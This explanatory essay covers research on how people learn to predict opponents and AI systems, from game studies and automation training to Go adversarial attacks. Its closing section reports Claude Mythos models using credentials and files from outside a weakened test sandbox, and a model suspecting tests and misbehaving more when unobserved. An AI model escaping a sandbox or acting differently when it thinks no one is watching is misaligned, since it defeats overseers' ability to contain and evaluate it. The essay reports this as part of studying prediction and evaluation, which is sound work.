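### Patterns people find and patterns they miss

In rock, paper, scissors, the only way to do better than chance is to predict the opponent. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, Brockbank and Vul (2024) had 217 students each play 300 rounds against one of seven programs. Each program followed a fixed rule 90% of the time and otherwise made one of the other two moves. A player who knew the rule could win 90% of rounds, while one who guessed would win a third.

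| What the program's next move depended on | Rounds that players won |
|---|---|
| Its own last move, or the player's last move | 58% to 67% |
| Its own last move and the result of the last round | 40% and 41% |
| Its own last two moves and the result of the last round | 34% |

The students quickly learned the rules of the simplest programs, such as one that copied their last move. They did much worse against a program that repeated its move after a win, switched after a loss to the move that would beat its previous one, and switched after a tie to the move that would lose to its previous one. They began to beat programs of this kind only in the last 100 rounds, and then reliably only after ties, so they had learned about a third of the rule. Against the most complex program, their results did not improve over 300 rounds of feedback.

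In a second experiment, the programs looked for patterns in the students' moves. Students beat the programs that tracked the simplest patterns, but lost to those that tracked combinations of several earlier events. Against the two most successful programs, only 8 of 46 students broke even or came out ahead. People therefore leave patterns in their play that they cannot remove, even while an opponent is exploiting those patterns. An AI seller with records of thousands of negotiations might predict a buyer better than the buyer can predict the seller.

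### Why more rounds did not help

A player could miss a pattern because they never think of it, can't confirm it from the results, or can't work out the right move even when they know the pattern. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, tried to separate these causes with a program built on an LLM. After each round, the program writes a guess about its opponent's strategy in ordinary language. It scores its top guesses by how well they predict the opponent's next moves, then plays according to the one with the highest score. With GPT-4o, the program beat most of the simple opponents easily and struggled with the complex ones, much as the students had.

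When the researchers gave the program its opponent's rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven opponents. It did almost as well when it had to pick the rule from a list of all seven. Its main difficulty was therefore generating the right rule. Keeping nine guesses instead of one made little difference, and making the guesses more varied made its results worse.

Hints about what to look for helped much more. When the researchers told the program to notice whether its opponent's switches depended on who had won the last round, it won 67% and 72% of rounds against the two opponents whose rules depended on their own last move and the last result. An example of a similar rule helped less (47% and 58%). Against the most complex opponent, even a full description, which listed nine conditions in 352 words, was not enough.

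This evidence comes from a model of human players, which differs from people in some ways. The model lost to the opponent that copied its last move, though people beat that opponent easily. Its improvement over time also matched the students' only loosely (a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.81 between two halves of the student group). Cross and colleagues suggested trying the hints on people but had not yet done so. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) found a related gap in GPT-5.4, which predicted an opponent's moves better when given the opponent's beliefs than when it had to work from past play.

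If people have the same difficulty, a buyer who can't predict a seller may learn little from another hundred ordinary negotiations. A suggestion from someone else, such as checking whether the seller concedes more at the end of the month, could help more.

### Learning when a system fails

People sometimes need to predict only whether a system will be right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Online workers could accept Marvin's answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. Or they could press a button to get the correct answer and earn nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so the workers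 could not judge the objects themselves and had to learn when Marvin failed.

One worker played with a version of Marvin that was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker learned to reject Marvin's answers about those but kept accepting its answers about small blue ones. The worker then learned to reject its answers about the blue ones, made another mistake on a red one, and finally put together what they had learned from several losses to work out that colour didn't matter. Most of the errors came before round 45.

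Workers earned more when Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, such as "red squares", than when they followed a compound one, such as "red squares or small circles". They also generally earned less when the objects had more features.

It also mattered how consistently Marvin's errors followed the rule. Workers improved with practice when Marvin made errors only on objects that fitted the rule, even if it was sometimes right about those objects. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others. The share of correct decisions in that version stayed close to 50%, although a worker who knew the rule could have been right at least 85% of the time. The rule was still worth knowing, because accepting Marvin's answer earned an average of 1 cent on an object outside the rule (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) but lost an average of 13 cents on an object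 that fitted it.

These results may slightly overstate how well people learned, because the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 workers they hired for each version. They did this to remove people who weren't trying, but it could also have removed some who tried and failed to learn. An AI seller whose replies vary by chance is probably closest to the version of Marvin that people could not learn. A buyer may see it refuse a good offer and accept a poor one on the same day, and either result can hide a rule it follows most of the time.

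### Ten games instead of five

More practice also did not help in a cooperative game. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) had 89 people try to guess words from one-word hints given by a program called WordBot. Some played five rounds and others ten, then everyone answered questions about how WordBot worked. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

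People who won more often had more accurate ideas about WordBot. Those who won less often were more likely to believe that it adjusted its hints after wrong guesses, which it rarely did, and that it remembered earlier rounds, which it never did. Understanding WordBot may have helped people win, but losing may also have made people look harder for a hidden strategy. Five extra rounds is not much practice, and the researchers asked people what they believed about WordBot instead of having them predict its hints.

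Knowing how WordBot was built would not have been enough to predict its hints either. It had access to a database with plenty of information about Paris, including that Paris is the capital of France, but its hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". A forecaster who took the design stance would have expected better hints.

Gero and colleagues also listened to 11 people think aloud as they played. Some made excuses for bad hints, while others blamed the program for hints that made sense, such as a word's opposite. People often changed their minds when they learned the target word. This feedback is useful because it shows whether a strange hint was a mistake or a clue that the player misread. A buyer rarely gets such feedback, because a seller that refuses an offer does not reveal its minimum price afterwards.

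### Training on failures

Experience with a reliable system can lead people to stop checking it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that both experts and beginners do this when they have several tasks to manage, and that simple practice does not prevent it. Making the system fail during training may help.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail. During training, it missed two of the ten faults for about half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

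In the test that followed, the aid detected nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had therefore learned far more from one miss than from the warning, and about as much as the second group had learned from the training.

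The lesson did not carry over to the aid's other function, diagnosis. At the end of the test, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. About a fifth of these students had looked up all the information needed to recognise that the diagnosis was wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Students who had received false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but did not check the system more often when the alarm was silent.

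Trainees can reasonably distrust only the part of a system they have seen fail, but they then need to see each part fail. The groups were small, and the test came too soon after the training to show how long the effect lasts.

Trainers cannot demonstrate every possible failure, so they also need to prepare people for new ones. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) had two groups of pilots practise control problems in a flight simulator. One group had predictable exercises, and the other had varied exercises without knowing what would come next. The second group did better in a later test with a surprise. Variety may therefore help people apply what they have learned to an unfamiliar failure. This was also a small simulator study, and it measured how well pilots responded to a surprise, not whether they could have predicted it.

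### Choosing a test

A player who wins every round can still have the wrong mental model of an opponent. Suppose a rock, paper, scissors program has just played rock and the player has beaten it with paper. The program will play paper next if it always plays the move that beats its own last move, or if it copies the player's last move. The player wins again with scissors, and both rules now predict scissors. The two rules predict the same moves as long as the player keeps winning.

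To tell the two rules apart, the player has to give up a win. When both rules predict scissors, the player can tie by playing scissors. A program that beats its own last move will then play rock, while one that copies the player will play scissors. If both programs follow their rules 90% of the time and make each other move 5% of the time, seeing rock raises the probability that the program beats its own last move from 50% to about 95%. This is a diagnostic test, like the buyer holding firm to see whether a seller still concedes. The player needs it only if they plan to change how they play, because either rule predicts the program's moves correctly if the player keeps playing the same way.

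A person has to think of the rival explanations before choosing a good test, but an automated search can try vast numbers of actions without any theory of why one might work. By the early 2020s, professional players of the board game Go had spent years playing against and studying programs far stronger than themselves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used this kind of search to train a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although human amateurs could beat it.

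Its most effective method was to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, and then surround the ring. KataGo did not recognise the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help. He won by predicting that KataGo would misjudge the ring, although he could not have predicted most of its moves.

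Experts had probably missed this weakness because good players seldom make the moves that set up the trap. Even thousands of expert games would contain few examples of it. The search wasn't limited to moves that good players make, but it needed a copy of KataGo to play against repeatedly. Buyers and governments rarely have such a copy of the system they face, but they might still benefit if someone else searches a similar system and publishes the result, as Pelrine benefited from the program's discovery.

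Developers can also try to fix a published weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the trap, training it repeatedly against new attacking programs, and replacing the type of neural network it used. Some stopped the known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on surrounding a ring of stones. After the defences, understanding this general weakness would have helped a player more than memorising the original sequence of moves.

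### When experience stops applying

A record of past behaviour is useful only if the system and the situation stay similar. An operator can change an AI seller's instructions overnight, for example by telling it to clear old stock, and the buyer will see the same name and friendly tone. Higher stakes can also change how a system behaves, even when the system itself stays the same, as when GPT-5.2 faced defeat in Payne's nuclear games.

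Experience with an old version of an AI can mislead people about a new one, even when the new one is better. In a companion paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that an update can make an AI more accurate and still lower the performance of the people who use it, if it introduces errors where they had learned to trust the old version. They measured an update's *compatibility* as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

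The payoffs from the Marvin game show how this can happen. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are small circles, and the old Marvin gets all of them wrong and everything else right. A worker who has learned this accepts Marvin's answers for the other 80 and earns $3.20. An update then cuts the errors from 20 to 10.

| Version | Errors per 100 objects | Compatibility | Earnings with the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
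| Old Marvin | 20, all on small circles | – | $3.20 |
| Update A | 10, all on small circles | 100% | $3.20 |
| Update B | 10, all on large squares | 87.5% | $1.20 |

With Update B, the worker still rejects the answers about small circles, which are now correct, and accepts 10 wrong answers about large squares. The worker therefore earns 70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents. A worker who relearned the pattern would earn $3.60 with either update, but the losses come before the relearning, and a worker who doesn't know about the update may blame them on bad luck.

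A forecaster can sometimes detect a change from a run of errors. Suppose a seller has accepted 90% of a buyer's offers at a certain price and then refuses two in a row. If nothing has changed, this happens 1% of the time. If the buyer thought there was a 5% chance that the operator had changed the seller, and a changed seller would refuse half of these offers, the probability of a change rises to:

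(0.05 × 0.25) / (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 57%

A third refusal would raise it to about 87%. This method works for common events but not rare ones. A buyer who deals with a seller twice a year could go through several versions without having enough results to notice a change.

A record of a model's behaviour can quickly go out of date, as two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude show. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the test scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Someone who relied on the old rate and forecast 39% for every scenario with the new version would have had a Brier score of about 0.16, compared with 0.03 for someone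 who knew the new rate.

The new rate may not apply outside the tests either. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the test changes the behaviour researchers are trying to measure.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test scenarios, researchers will see it misbehave in 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.7% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.3% of them. Running another thousand scenarios of the same kind would only measure the 4.7% more precisely. To predict the 18.3%, a forecaster would need results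 from real tasks, or from tests the model cannot distinguish from real tasks.
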